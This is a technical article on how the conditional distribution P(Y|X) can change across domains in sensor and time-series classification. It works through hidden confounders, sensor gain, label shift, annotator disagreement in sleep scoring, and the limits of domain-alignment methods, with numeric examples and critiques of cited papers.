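In the watch example from the first section, 10% of the source windows with a particular slow rhythmic swing came from stirring a pot. Let h be the wrist the watch is worn on. Suppose that this swing comes from stirring 42% of the time on the dominant wrist and 2% of the time on the other, and that 20% of the source windows with this swing came from dominant wrists. The average is 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%. If a target wearer has the watch on the dominant wrist, the same window has a 42% chance of coming from stirring, even though nothing about stirring,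 walking or the sensor has changed.

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) starts from this equation. A confounder is a variable that affects both the input and the label. One example is predicting disease from age, gender and diet at several health centres, where socio-economic status affects both diet and disease but is missing from the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) proves that a change in the frequency of a hidden confounder can change P(y|x) with every other mechanism fixed. In its medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, the recovery rate among treated patients can change even though the treatment works as before at each level of severity.

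Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide distribution shifts into observable and unobservable parts, and note that the established remedies address only the observable part.

The size of the change has a simple limit. For any window,

$$\left|P_S(y\mid w)-P_T(y\mid w)\right|\le\Big[\max_h P(y\mid w,h)-\min_h P(y\mid w,h)\Big]\cdot\tfrac12\sum_h\left|P_S(h\mid w)-P_T(h\mid w)\right|.$$

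The bracket measures how much h matters to the label once the window is known. The sum measures how differently h is distributed in the two domains for that window. In the wrist example they are 0.40 and 0.8, and their product is the full difference of 32 percentage points. If either is zero, the conditional stays equal. This happens, for example, when h adds no information about the label beyond what the window shows, or when the window reveals the value of h.

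The equation alone proves little, because it fits any difference between domains. If h is just the name of the domain, the "fixed" mechanism P(y|w,h) is only a list of the domains' separate conditionals. The equation is informative only if h takes the same values in many domains, because source data can then show how the label depends on h. Prashant and colleagues explicitly assume that every value of the hidden variable that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

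### A change of gain

A sensor's gain is the factor by which it multiplies the quantity it measures. Take two equally common classes with true movement levels m = 1 and m = 2, and a recorded value

$$x = g\,m + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is normal noise with variance 1. The gain g is 1 in the source and 2 in the target. The class frequencies are the same in both domains.

The first and second classes have levels 1 and 2 in the source, and 2 and 4 in the target. In the source, a reading of 2.5 is closer to the second class's level, and that class has a probability of 0.73. In the target, the same reading is closer to the first class's level, and the second class has a probability of only 0.27. The best cut-off for choosing the second class is 1.5 in the source and 3 in the target.

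| | Source rule in the source | Source rule in the target | Best rule in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 69% | 65% | 84% |
| Average of ten readings | 94% | 53% | 99.9% |

With one reading, the accuracy drop is small and easy to miss because noise already causes many errors in the source. The loss is clearer when compared with the 84% accuracy possible in the target, where the higher gain makes the classes easier to tell apart.

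With ten readings from the same activity, the source classifier becomes much more accurate in the source domain but almost useless in the target, where it assigns nearly every window to the second class. For n readings with average x̄, the log-odds of the second class are n(x̄ − 1.5) in the source and 2n(x̄ − 3) in the target. These have opposite signs for any average between 1.5 and 3, and both grow in proportion to n, so a longer window pushes one probability close to 1 and the other close to 0. Classifier errors can compound in this way because each reading carries a little evidence, which the source model misjudges in the same direction every time.

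A window does not always contain enough information to identify the gain. A source window from the second class and a target window from the first both have an average level of 2 and the same noise, so they follow the same distribution however long they are. Rescaling every window to the same average would remove the gain, but also the only difference between the classes. A classifier trained on equal amounts of data from both gains would learn a probability of 0.5 for a reading of 2.5, which is wrong in both domains.

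Prashant and colleagues prove that when inputs have more dimensions, each adding information about the hidden variable, some inputs identify its value almost with certainty. In the gain example, windows at level 1 or level 4 identify the hidden variable's value, but half the windows in the pooled data are at level 2, where its two values are equally likely.

If the gain multiplied the noise as well as the movement, the readings within a target window would be twice as spread out, and a model could infer the gain from a long enough window. It could also infer the gain from a recording of the wearer doing both activities, since the levels would be 1 and 2 with one gain and 2 and 4 with the other. Methods that infer the hidden variable from context in this way rely on weaker assumptions than equal conditionals.

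### Time lags, sampling rates and physical constants

A time lag works the same way. Suppose insulin is high exactly when glucose was high a fixed time earlier, and the delay is 10 minutes in a younger person and 20 in an older one. If glucose peaked 10 minutes ago and was otherwise normal throughout the window, the correct label is "high" for the younger person and "not high" for the older one. A classifier that receives only the glucose readings cannot determine the delay, so it has to give the same answer for both people. Adding past insulin readings can reveal the delay, but only if the window contains an earlier glucose peak and the insulin response to it.

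A plain list of readings leaves out the sampling rate, which is the number of readings per second. Suppose a watch records 50 times per second while its wearer walks, swinging an arm once per second. Another watch records 25 times per second while its wearer stirs a pot once every two seconds. Both cycles take up 50 readings, so the windows look alike if the movements have a similar shape and strength. In general, the length of a cycle in readings is the sampling rate divided by the movement's frequency, so a model that receives only the readings cannot separate the rate from the frequency. Unlike a gain, the sampling rate is usually known, and converting all recordings to a common rate removes the ambiguity.

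In other cases, the hidden variable is a constant of the process. *Disentangled State Space Representations* (Miladinović, Gondal and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of gravity acting on a bouncing ball, rate constants in a chemical reaction, and the person swinging a bat. In each case, the distribution of the next observation given the past differs between domains, but its distribution given both the past and the constants is the same in every domain.

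One experiment tested this on simulated populations of predators and prey. All 10,000 series started from the same populations but developed differently, because each had its own four rate constants, drawn at random between 0.5 and 4.5. Given 50 noisy observations of a new series, the models had to predict the next 150. The average error was 24.7 for an ordinary LSTM, 3.56 for a model with a hidden state but no variable for the domain, and 1.00 for the same kind of model with a domain variable. The LSTM's error had a standard deviation of 30, so the exact ratio between its error and the others means little.

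All three models had the same 50 observations, so missing information cannot explain the gap. Those observations contained information about the constants, but the LSTM's predictions still drifted away. A window that reveals a hidden variable makes equal conditionals possible, but a trained model may still fail to infer that variable.

### History cut off by a short window

The part of a recording before the window is also a hidden variable, so the conditional distributions can be equal across domains given a whole day of recording and still differ given a two-second window. In the averaging equation, let w be the last two seconds and h everything before them. If the same two seconds tend to follow different histories in each domain, P(y|w) can differ between domains.

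Suppose an alarm has to fire when a resting person's heart rate is abnormally high, and its input window contains only a reading of 110 beats per minute. Suppose also that the chance that something is wrong is 1% if the wearer has just exercised and 30% otherwise. Exercise might precede 90% of such windows in an athlete and 20% in an office worker, so the average risk would be 3.9% for the athlete and 24.2% for the office worker. Yet the risk depends on the full day's history in the same way for both people. A classifier could tell the cases apart if its window covered the last hour, but not if it covered only the last ten seconds.

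The u and v example shows that the result can depend on exactly where the window begins. If the forecaster sees only the latest value of v, the conditionals differ between the two runs, because v = 1 leads to 5 in one and to 5.66 in the other. If it sees two consecutive values, it can solve the rule for the hidden variable:

$$u_{t-1}^3=\frac{v_t-3\,v_{t-1}}{2}.$$

The values 1 and 5 give u = 1, and the values 1 and 5.66 give u = 1.1. Once the forecaster knows u, it can compute every later value, so the conditionals are equal again. The same pair of domains can therefore satisfy the covariate shift assumption for a window of two steps and violate it for a window of one. If the measurements were noisy, two values would give only a rough estimate of u, and the difference between domains would shrink gradually as the window grew.

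Cutting off the history does not make the conditionals differ when a given window has the same distribution of earlier histories in both domains, as in the first section's settled series that share a next-step rule. Differences arise when something outside the series drives it, as a wearer's daily routine drives heart rate.

Chen, Shen and colleagues describe the same problem in forecasting in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, where temporal context, whether or not the data record it, can bias a trained model's predictions in particular situations. A public holiday would be a simple example, because electricity use in the previous 24 hours looks like that of an ordinary working day, but use on the holiday itself differs.

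### Hidden confounding as an explanation for failures in new domains

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden variables to explain two findings that had puzzled researchers. First, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average error on pooled data, often does as well in new domains as methods designed to generalise to them. Second, models given every available input often do better in new domains than models given only the causes of the label, although the causal relationships are the ones that should carry over.

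In their explanation, each domain has its own distribution of a hidden variable U. If U affects only the inputs, and the inputs cause the label, the result is covariate shift. If U affects only the label, and the label causes the inputs, the result is label shift. If U affects both, then P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once, so a method that assumes one of them is fixed is unreliable.

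One simulation by Reddy and colleagues shows how badly a hidden cause, U, can mislead a model. Ignoring noise, X = 0.3U and Y = X − 2U, and U averages −2 in one training domain and 2 in the other. Raising X by one unit while U stays fixed raises Y by one. But the centres of the two domains lie at (−0.6, 3.4) and (0.6, −3.4), so a line through them falls by about 5.7 for every unit of X. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a relationship that holds within each group. They plot the same reversal for a linear model trained on X alone, and report similar behaviour from methods designed for new domains.

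#### The theorem

They then try to prove that good generalisation requires learning relationships specific to each domain. The proof uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. With E for the domain and φ for the features that the model computes from its input, the following identity always holds:

$$I(Y;\varphi)=I(\varphi;Y\mid E)+I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\varphi).$$

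The right-hand side contains the information the features carry about the label within each domain, the amount of label shift, and the amount of concept shift. Reddy and colleagues combine this with a matching identity for shifts in the features, and subtract the information lost between the features and the final prediction. They claim that the shift terms cancel whenever U affects both X and Y and either X causes Y or Y causes X. The best strategy would then be to maximise the information the features carry about the label within each domain.

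The cancellation does not hold in general. For the case where X causes Y, the proof needs the inequalities I(φ;E|Y) ≥ I(φ;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|φ). But for any three quantities

$$I(\varphi;E\mid Y)-I(\varphi;E)=I(Y;E\mid\varphi)-I(Y;E).$$

The first inequality makes this difference at least zero, and the second makes it at most zero. Both can hold only if it is exactly zero, which assumes the conclusion. The case where Y causes X has the same problem.

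In the gain example, the claimed formula is off by half a bit. With very long windows and equal amounts of data from both gains, a window's level identifies the class perfectly if the gain is known, which is one bit of information. Without the gain, half of the windows are at level 2, which gives no information about the class, so only half a bit remains, while the formula still gives one bit. The theorem requires the gain to affect the label. It doesn't in this example, but letting it change the class frequencies from 50% to 51% would barely alter the numbers. Reddy and colleagues' ICLR slides still state the theorem.

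The valid identity implies only that knowing the domain makes the features more informative about the label whenever the concept shift term is larger than the label shift term. A model can use this extra information only if its input indicates the domain, or at least the likely value of the hidden variable.

#### The experiments on real data

The real data are eight tables from the TableShift benchmark, on subjects such as hospital readmission, income and diabetes. None is used to test a time-series classifier, so the results are relevant to sequences only because the same argument applies to both. Reddy and colleagues estimated all four kinds of shift and found all four in every dataset, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. Their estimates of concept shift are between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight datasets. These estimates cannot be right, because a yes-or-no label has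 at most one bit of uncertainty and learning the domain cannot remove more than that.

Finding all four shifts would not identify a hidden cause, because a change in the labelling rule can produce the same pattern. Eligibility rules for food stamps, one of the paper's examples, differ between American states. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible hidden confounders for each dataset, which yields plausible candidates but no evidence that any of them affects the data.

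The accuracy results are more useful. The ERM models are XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a plain neural network. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training domain, and VREx penalises differences in error between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

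| Method | Training domains, all inputs | New domains, well-established causes only | New domains, probable causes added | New domains, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

ERM did best in new domains, but these figures are averages over five random hyperparameter settings, which could penalise methods that need careful tuning. When Reddy and colleagues tuned three of the methods on five datasets, ERM still had the highest accuracy in new domains at 80.9%, narrowly ahead of Group DRO at 79.6% and well ahead of IRM at 65.5%.

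The figures give less support to the claim about non-causal inputs. Most of the improvement came from adding probable causes to the well-established ones, which raised XGBoost's accuracy in new domains by almost seven points. Adding the remaining inputs raised it by another 0.3 points, but lowered the accuracy of the neural network, Group DRO and VREx. The list of well-established causes may have left out some real ones, which is a simpler explanation and fits these results at least as well.

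#### The experiments on simulated data

The simulations test the mechanism more directly because the experimenters know and control U. They trained on domains where U had a mean of −2 or 2, tested on domains where it had a mean of 0 or 4, and gave the model up to 20 extra inputs that were noisy readings of U but did not cause the label. Error and concept shift both fell as the number of extra inputs rose. Making a single extra input less noisy had the same effect.

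The averaging equation predicts this result, because an input that tracks the hidden variable narrows down P_d(h|w), so the domain's own frequencies matter less. In these linear simulations, the model also extrapolated to a mean of 4, beyond the training range. With nonlinear relationships and little overlap in U between domains, models that received X alone learned one global function that did not distinguish the domains. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean and quantiles, improved the predictions, and inputs that tracked U improved them most.

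## Signals caused by the class: label frequencies and class-specific patterns

P(Y|X) can also differ between domains without any hidden variable. Walking produces the wrist signal, and the classifier infers the activity from that signal. The correct inference depends on how often the wearer walks and what signal their walking produces, and both vary between people.

### Predicting an effect and predicting a cause

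Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that whether a conditional distribution should carry over to a new domain depends on the direction of causation. They call prediction causal when the input causes the label and anticausal when the label causes the input. One of their causal examples is predicting from a genetic sequence how a cell will splice it, meaning which pieces it will cut out and which it will join. Their anticausal example is recognising a handwritten digit, because the intention to write a 7 produces the image.

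The argument rests on the assumption that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of the cause's distribution. For example, genetic sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery is stable enough that a model of it might transfer. In causal prediction, where X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), so a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), and covariate shift is what we would expect. In anticausal prediction, where Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y), so by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) usually changes when the class frequencies do.

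This is a reason to expect stability but doesn't guarantee it, because mechanisms can change and the argument assumes that no hidden variable affects both X and Y. The evidence from Schölkopf and colleagues is also indirect, because they tested whether unlabelled data improves a model, not how stable a conditional is under shift. If X causes Y, the distribution of inputs should hold no information about P(Y|X), so extra unlabelled inputs shouldn't help. They sorted published results by causal direction, which they judged themselves. In seven regression datasets where the label causes some of the inputs, unlabelled data reduced the error every time (p = 0.016, the smallest value their test can give for seven datasets). In nine datasets where the inputs cause the label, they found no significant improvement (p = 0.65).

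*Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) gives a second argument, which does not rely on the independence assumption. If the domain and the label both affect the signal, they usually become dependent once the signal is known, because it is their common effect. For example, if two watches have different gains, learning which watch produced a given reading changes the odds between two activities. Assuming covariate shift when something external changes the inputs therefore means tacitly treating those inputs as causes of the label.

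### Which kind of task is it?

Most sensor tasks look anticausal, meaning that the class causes the signal. The sleep stage shapes the brain activity that an electroencephalogram (EEG) records, a person's physical activity moves the accelerometer, and a cracked bearing changes a machine's vibration. Causal tasks include forecasting electricity demand from the weather and Storkey's example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. Among text tasks, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) classifies summarisation, parsing and tagging as causal, because people produce the output from the text, and sentiment analysis of reviews as anticausal.

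Data on X and Y alone don't reveal the causal direction. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) explains that a correlation between storks and births is consistent with storks bringing babies, babies attracting storks, or economic development driving both. Determining the direction requires knowing how the data were collected. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) proposes asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the input beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result is anticausal. It could change a dermatologist's visual rating of the lesion, so predicting the rating is causal.

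By this test, sleep staging is causal as datasets usually define it. The sleep stage shapes the EEG, but a human scorer assigns the label after looking at the recording. If the scorer uses nothing else, P(Y|X) describes the scorer's habits and stays the same even if deep sleep becomes rarer. Activity labels usually come from a script or an observer, and fault labels from engineers who damaged or inspected the part, so those tasks remain anticausal.

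Some inputs mix the two kinds. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the example of predicting a disease from risk factors, which cause it, and symptoms, which it causes. Write X_C for the causes and X_E for the effects. If the domain changes only the distribution of X_C, and X_C affects X_E only through the disease, then

$$P(Y\mid X_C,X_E)=\frac{P(Y\mid X_C)\,P(X_E\mid Y)}{\sum_y P(y\mid X_C)\,P(X_E\mid y)}.$$

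Nothing on the right depends on the domain, so covariate shift holds even though some inputs are effects of the label.

For example, a bearing might develop a fault in 20% of heavily loaded machines and 2% of lightly loaded ones, with strong vibration in 80% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones under either load. A strongly vibrating machine then has a 67% chance of a fault under heavy load and 14% under light load, regardless of how many of a factory's machines are heavily loaded. If the classifier doesn't receive the load as an input, the load becomes a hidden variable, and the chance of a fault given strong vibration depends on the factory's mix of heavy and light loads.

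Load may also affect vibration directly, in which case P(X|Y) changes with the mix of loads. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) points out that this does no harm if the classifier also receives the load as an input and the other relationships hold. Even at the same load, P(X|Y) differs across domains if the domain affects vibration in another way, such as through a different sensor mounting.

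### When a class becomes rarer

Experimenters often ask volunteers to spend equal time on each activity. Suppose that walking makes up half of the training windows but only 10% of a target wearer's day, and that each activity produces the same signals as before. This is label shift. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two classes by the change in their relative frequency:

$$\frac{P_T(y\mid x)}{P_T(y'\mid x)}=\frac{P_S(y\mid x)}{P_S(y'\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P_T(y)/P_T(y')}{P_S(y)/P_S(y')}.$$

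Suppose the source classifier gives a window a probability of 0.80 of being walking, which is odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds of walking were 1 to 1 in the source domain and are 1 to 9 in the target domain, so the window's odds fall to 4 to 9 and its probability to 0.31. The source classifier still labels the window as walking, although the window is now more likely to be something else. The same is true of every window with a source probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The largest fall is from 0.75 to 0.25, while a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.991.

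Longer windows therefore reduce the damage. Take the earlier example with movement levels of 1 and 2 and noise of variance 1, but leave the gain alone and let the class at level 2 fall from 50% to 10% of cases. For n readings with average x̄, its log-odds are

$$n(\bar x-1.5)-\ln 9 .$$

The evidence from the signal grows with the number of readings n, but the correction for class frequency stays at about 2.2. With one reading, the source rule is 69% accurate in the target and the best rule is 90% accurate, mainly because the best rule nearly always picks the common class. With ten readings, the source rule is 94% accurate and the best rule 97%. A change of gain does more harm as n grows, because every extra reading adds to the error.

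A model that reads neighbouring windows also depends on the order of the labels, which can differ between wearers even when their class frequencies are equal. Suppose two wearers each walk half the time and stand the other half. One continues the current activity from one window to the next with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.6. If the windows on either side are known to be walking, the odds that the middle one is walking too, ignoring its own signal, are 81 to 1 for the first wearer and 2.25 to 1 for the second. If the middle window's signal is 10 times as likely under standing as under walking, the probability of walking becomes 89% for the first wearer and 18% for the second.

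Pure label shift can be corrected without target labels. Suppose a detector flags 80% of walking windows and 20% of the others. If it flags 26% of the target windows, the share of walking, q, must satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.26, so q is 10%. Bayes' rule can then adjust the model's predictions to this frequency. With more classes, the same approach works if no class's signal distribution is a weighted mixture of the others', which is one of the conditions in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*. Training the model to produce features that look alike in both domains is a poor substitute, because a difference in class frequencies puts a lower bound on the error of this method.

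### When a class produces different signals

People also walk differently. Albert, Toledo and colleagues (2012), in *Using Mobile Phones for Activity Recognition in Parkinson's Patients*, recorded 18 healthy people and eight patients with a phone's accelerometer. A classifier trained on the healthy group identified 60.3% of the patients' activities correctly, against 92.2% for one trained on patients. Albert and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in movement. The 92.2% is probably too high, because cross-validation across all samples can train and test on windows from the same patient. The results also don't establish whether the same signals corresponded to different activities in the two groups or the patients' signals never occurred in the healthy group.

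When both P(X|Y) and P(Y) may change, unlabelled target data generally can't reveal which of them did. In a simplified version of the walking example, each window is either rhythmic or not, and the detector predicts walking when a window is rhythmic. In the source, half the windows are walking. Walking windows are rhythmic 80% of the time and standing windows 20%, because people sometimes wash dishes while standing. In the target, 26% of windows are rhythmic, and at least three explanations fit that number exactly.

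| Explanation | Share of walking | Chance of walking if rhythmic | Chance of walking if not | Accuracy of the source rule | Accuracy of "always standing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: the wearer walks less | 10% | 31% | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Covariate shift: P(Y\|X) is fixed | 36% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| Class-conditional shift: only 32% of walking is rhythmic | 50% | 62% | 46% | 56% | 50% |

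Collecting more unlabelled windows would only confirm the 26%. More generally, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible target P(Y|X).

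Their example is a mixture of two bell curves whose proportions change, which fits both covariate shift and label shift. They state that the two explanations give different errors for every classifier, but the errors are equal if the source classes are equally common and the classifier cuts midway between them. The source rule above, for example, scores 80% under both. The conclusion still holds because other classifiers have different errors under the two explanations (see the last column).

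Garg and colleagues also propose a method that estimates target accuracy from the model's confidence. On image and text datasets, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They note that it must fail for some shifts. In the walking example, it would give the same estimate for all three rows because the inputs are the same.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the limit to models that output a set of possible labels, which must include the correct one for a given share of the examples in each class. Without target labels, sets that meet this condition and are small enough to be useful also require a restriction on the target P(Y|X).

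Several restrictions would do:

- P(X|Y) may change only by shifting and stretching the inputs. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) gives this as an exception to the rule that a changing P(X|Y) is not identifiable. In the gain example, long target windows cluster at levels 2 and 4. If one factor multiplied both classes, it must be 2, and the lower cluster is the class that used to be at level 1. If the classes could move freely, the class at level 2 may have stayed there while the other jumped from 1 to 4.
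- Several labelled sources may show how the conditionals vary. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes that a few mixture weights describe how each domain differs, and then recovers the target's joint distribution.
- The mathematical form of each class's distribution may be known. Under that condition, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, prove that in anticausal tasks the excess error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled target examples. In causal tasks unlabelled examples don't help at all, and labelled source data help only if P(Y|X) is the same.

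When the class causes the signal, the distribution of the class given the signal is less stable across domains, but unlabelled data are more informative about it. That information is hard to use because nobody knows the exact form of the distribution of a window with hundreds of numbers.

### When people label the same signal differently

Castro and colleagues use the term "annotation shift" when people in different domains would label the same input differently. This shift changes P(Y|X) directly, and they see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some of the data.

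Sleep research can measure agreement between scorers unusually cleanly, because several people can score the same recording. In *Multicentre sleep-stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023) gave the same 50 overnight recordings to ten scorers from seven centres. The scorers were told to follow the same rulebook, which assigns each 30-second epoch to wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, or one of three other stages, N1 to N3. Overall agreement was κ = 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.86 for REM sleep and 0.41 for N1, the light stage between waking and sleep. All ten scorers agreed on 48% of the epochs.

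Every scorer labelled the same inputs, so any systematic difference between two scorers is a difference in P(Y|X) alone. If scorers had only wavered in the same way on hard epochs, P(Y|X) would be less certain but still equal across scorers. These scorers had consistent habits. One labelled 987 minutes as N1 and another 3,023, and the totals for N3, the deepest stage, ranged from 2,659 to 6,373 minutes. The three pairs from the same centre had the three highest pairwise agreements (0.78 to 0.85), while the lowest for any pair was 0.58. A classifier that copied one scorer of that last pair perfectly would have an agreement of only 0.58 with the other.

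Training may reduce the problem. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026), three scorers, each with at least ten years' experience, reviewed the manual together before independently scoring 30 people. Agreement was 0.932 overall and 0.859 in severe sleep apnoea, where breathing interruptions fragment sleep. The study had no comparison group without the joint session, so we can't tell how much the session contributed.

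Other labels are less reliable. *Temporal and sleep stage-dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* reports second-by-second agreement on breathing events of at most κ = 0.32. The scorers agreed on 94% of seconds, but that figure is high because most seconds contain no event. *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, on prolonged seizures without convulsions, reports that two raters scored 107 of 469 recordings differently.

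Label definitions also change over time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The same recorded vital signs could have different correct labels before and after such a change.

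### When the signal settles the label

A good objection to much of this is that when a signal almost surely determines its label, Bayes' rule leaves little room for P(Y|X) to change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that covariate shift holds for a deterministic label even when the label causes the input. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) develops the objection as a dialogue between two students. One argues that most supervised learning imitates human annotators, and that datasets often use several annotators per item to make the label nearly deterministic. If the annotation process is also shared across domains, P(Y|X) is stable. The other replies that some labels don't come from the input, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

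The objection depends mainly on the condition that the process is shared. In the gain example, a long window at level 2 almost certainly belongs to one class in the source and to the other in the target. The label is nearly deterministic within each domain, but the conditional reverses. For the objection to hold, a window must determine the label regardless of domain. Changes in class frequency are then harmless, and so are changes in P(X|Y), provided no class starts to produce windows that used to belong to another.

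Labelled data from several domains can be used to test the assumption of equal conditional distributions. The test is to train one classifier on the pooled data, without the domain as an input. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of the windows that are equally common in two domains, the two conditional distributions can differ by at most 2 percentage points on average over those windows. This test can't be run for a target domain without labels.

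Some tasks come close to meeting the condition. In *Assessing the Transferability of Physical Activity Type Detection Models*, models trained and tested within one age group detected lying, sitting and standing with an F-score above 99% (the F-score combines missed and false detections). They often confused walking on level ground with walking on slopes or stairs, especially when they used only an accelerometer. *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi et al., 2021) reports 97% agreement on seizures, including prolonged ones, across 1,528 recordings, although high raw agreement is easy to achieve if most recordings contain no seizure.

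Sleep staging meets the condition only in part. Nikkonen and colleagues had ten scorers label the same sleep epochs. Most of the scorers chose N1 for roughly 3,300 epochs, and all ten agreed on 141 of those. People may also use other information when the input is ambiguous. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) gives the example of a blurred object in a photograph, which an annotator may identify from the background. Similarly, if a sleep scorer relies on the time of night, the label depends on information outside the window.

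Even when the input fully determines the label, a trained model can be inaccurate. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) restricts its easy tasks to those with fully predictive features and studies why ordinary training still fails on them. If every cyclist in the training data wore a loose strap, the strap's rattle would predict cycling as well as the movement does, and a classifier that relied on the rattle would fail on cyclists with tight straps.

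## Why making features look alike across domains does not equalise the conditional

The most common way to use unlabelled target recordings is alignment, which trains a model to turn windows into features whose distribution is nearly the same in every domain. Such features are called a domain-invariant representation. The hope is that a classifier that works on the source features will then also work on the target features.

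### How alignment works

An aligned model has two parts. An encoder φ turns a window x into a list of numbers z = φ(x), and a classifier f predicts the label from z. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the usual training objective as

$$\min_{\phi,f}\; R_S(f\circ\phi)+\alpha\, d\big(P_S(Z),P_T(Z)\big).$$

The first term is the error on labelled source windows. The second is a distance d between the source and target features, and α sets its weight. The distance doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled target windows are enough to estimate it.

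Methods differ mainly in their choice of d. In adversarial training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to predict which domain a feature vector came from, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. Other methods directly compare statistics such as the features' averages or covariances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of a large family of functions of the features, and optimal transport measures how much movement is needed to turn one domain's feature distribution into the other's. For time series, some methods also match the frequency content or the correlations between sensor channels.

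### The bound behind the method

The usual justification is a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, call the foundation of many recent alignment methods. Without the terms for finite samples, it states that for any classifier h in a family H

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+d_{H\Delta H}(P_S,P_T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[R_S(h')+R_T(h')\big].$$

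The middle term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between the pair's disagreement rates on source and target inputs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest total error that a single classifier can reach on the two domains.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most the middle term. On source inputs they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

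Alignment targets the first two terms of the bound but not λ, the term that accounts for concept shift. In the gain example, two equally common classes move from levels 1 and 2 to levels 2 and 4, so the second source class and the first target class produce identical windows. Any label that is right for one of these groups is wrong for the other. Each group makes up half of its domain, so any classifier's source and target error rates sum to at least 0.5, and λ is therefore at least 0.5. Suppose instead that the second class had stayed at level 2 and the first had moved to level 4. The unlabelled windows would look the same, but a classifier that assigned level 2 to the second class and levels 1 and 4 to the first would be right in both domains, given long windows, so λ would be close to zero. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish these two cases, however much of it is available.

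Alignment training can also raise λ, which people can't measure, while lowering the measurable part of the bound. Fixing the encoder limits the classifiers to those that read its features. Johansson and colleagues prove that this restriction can never raise the middle term or lower λ.

### Equal conditionals for windows, unequal conditionals for features

Suppose that covariate shift holds exactly, so P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. The conditional given the features is an average over all the windows that the encoder maps to the same z:

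$$P_d(y\mid z)=\frac{\int_{\phi(x)=z}P(y\mid x)\,P_d(x)\,dx}{\int_{\phi(x)=z}P_d(x)\,dx}.$$

The averaging equation for hidden variables also applies here. The encoder turns part of the window into a hidden variable, and P_d(x), which differs between domains, determines the weights in the average.

For example, an encoder might map two windows to the same feature, one that comes from walking 90% of the time in both domains and one that comes from walking 20% of the time. If the first window is three times as common as the second in the source, the probability of walking given that feature is 0.725. If the proportions are reversed in the target, the probability is 0.375. A classifier trained on the source would predict walking in both domains and usually be wrong on these windows in the target.

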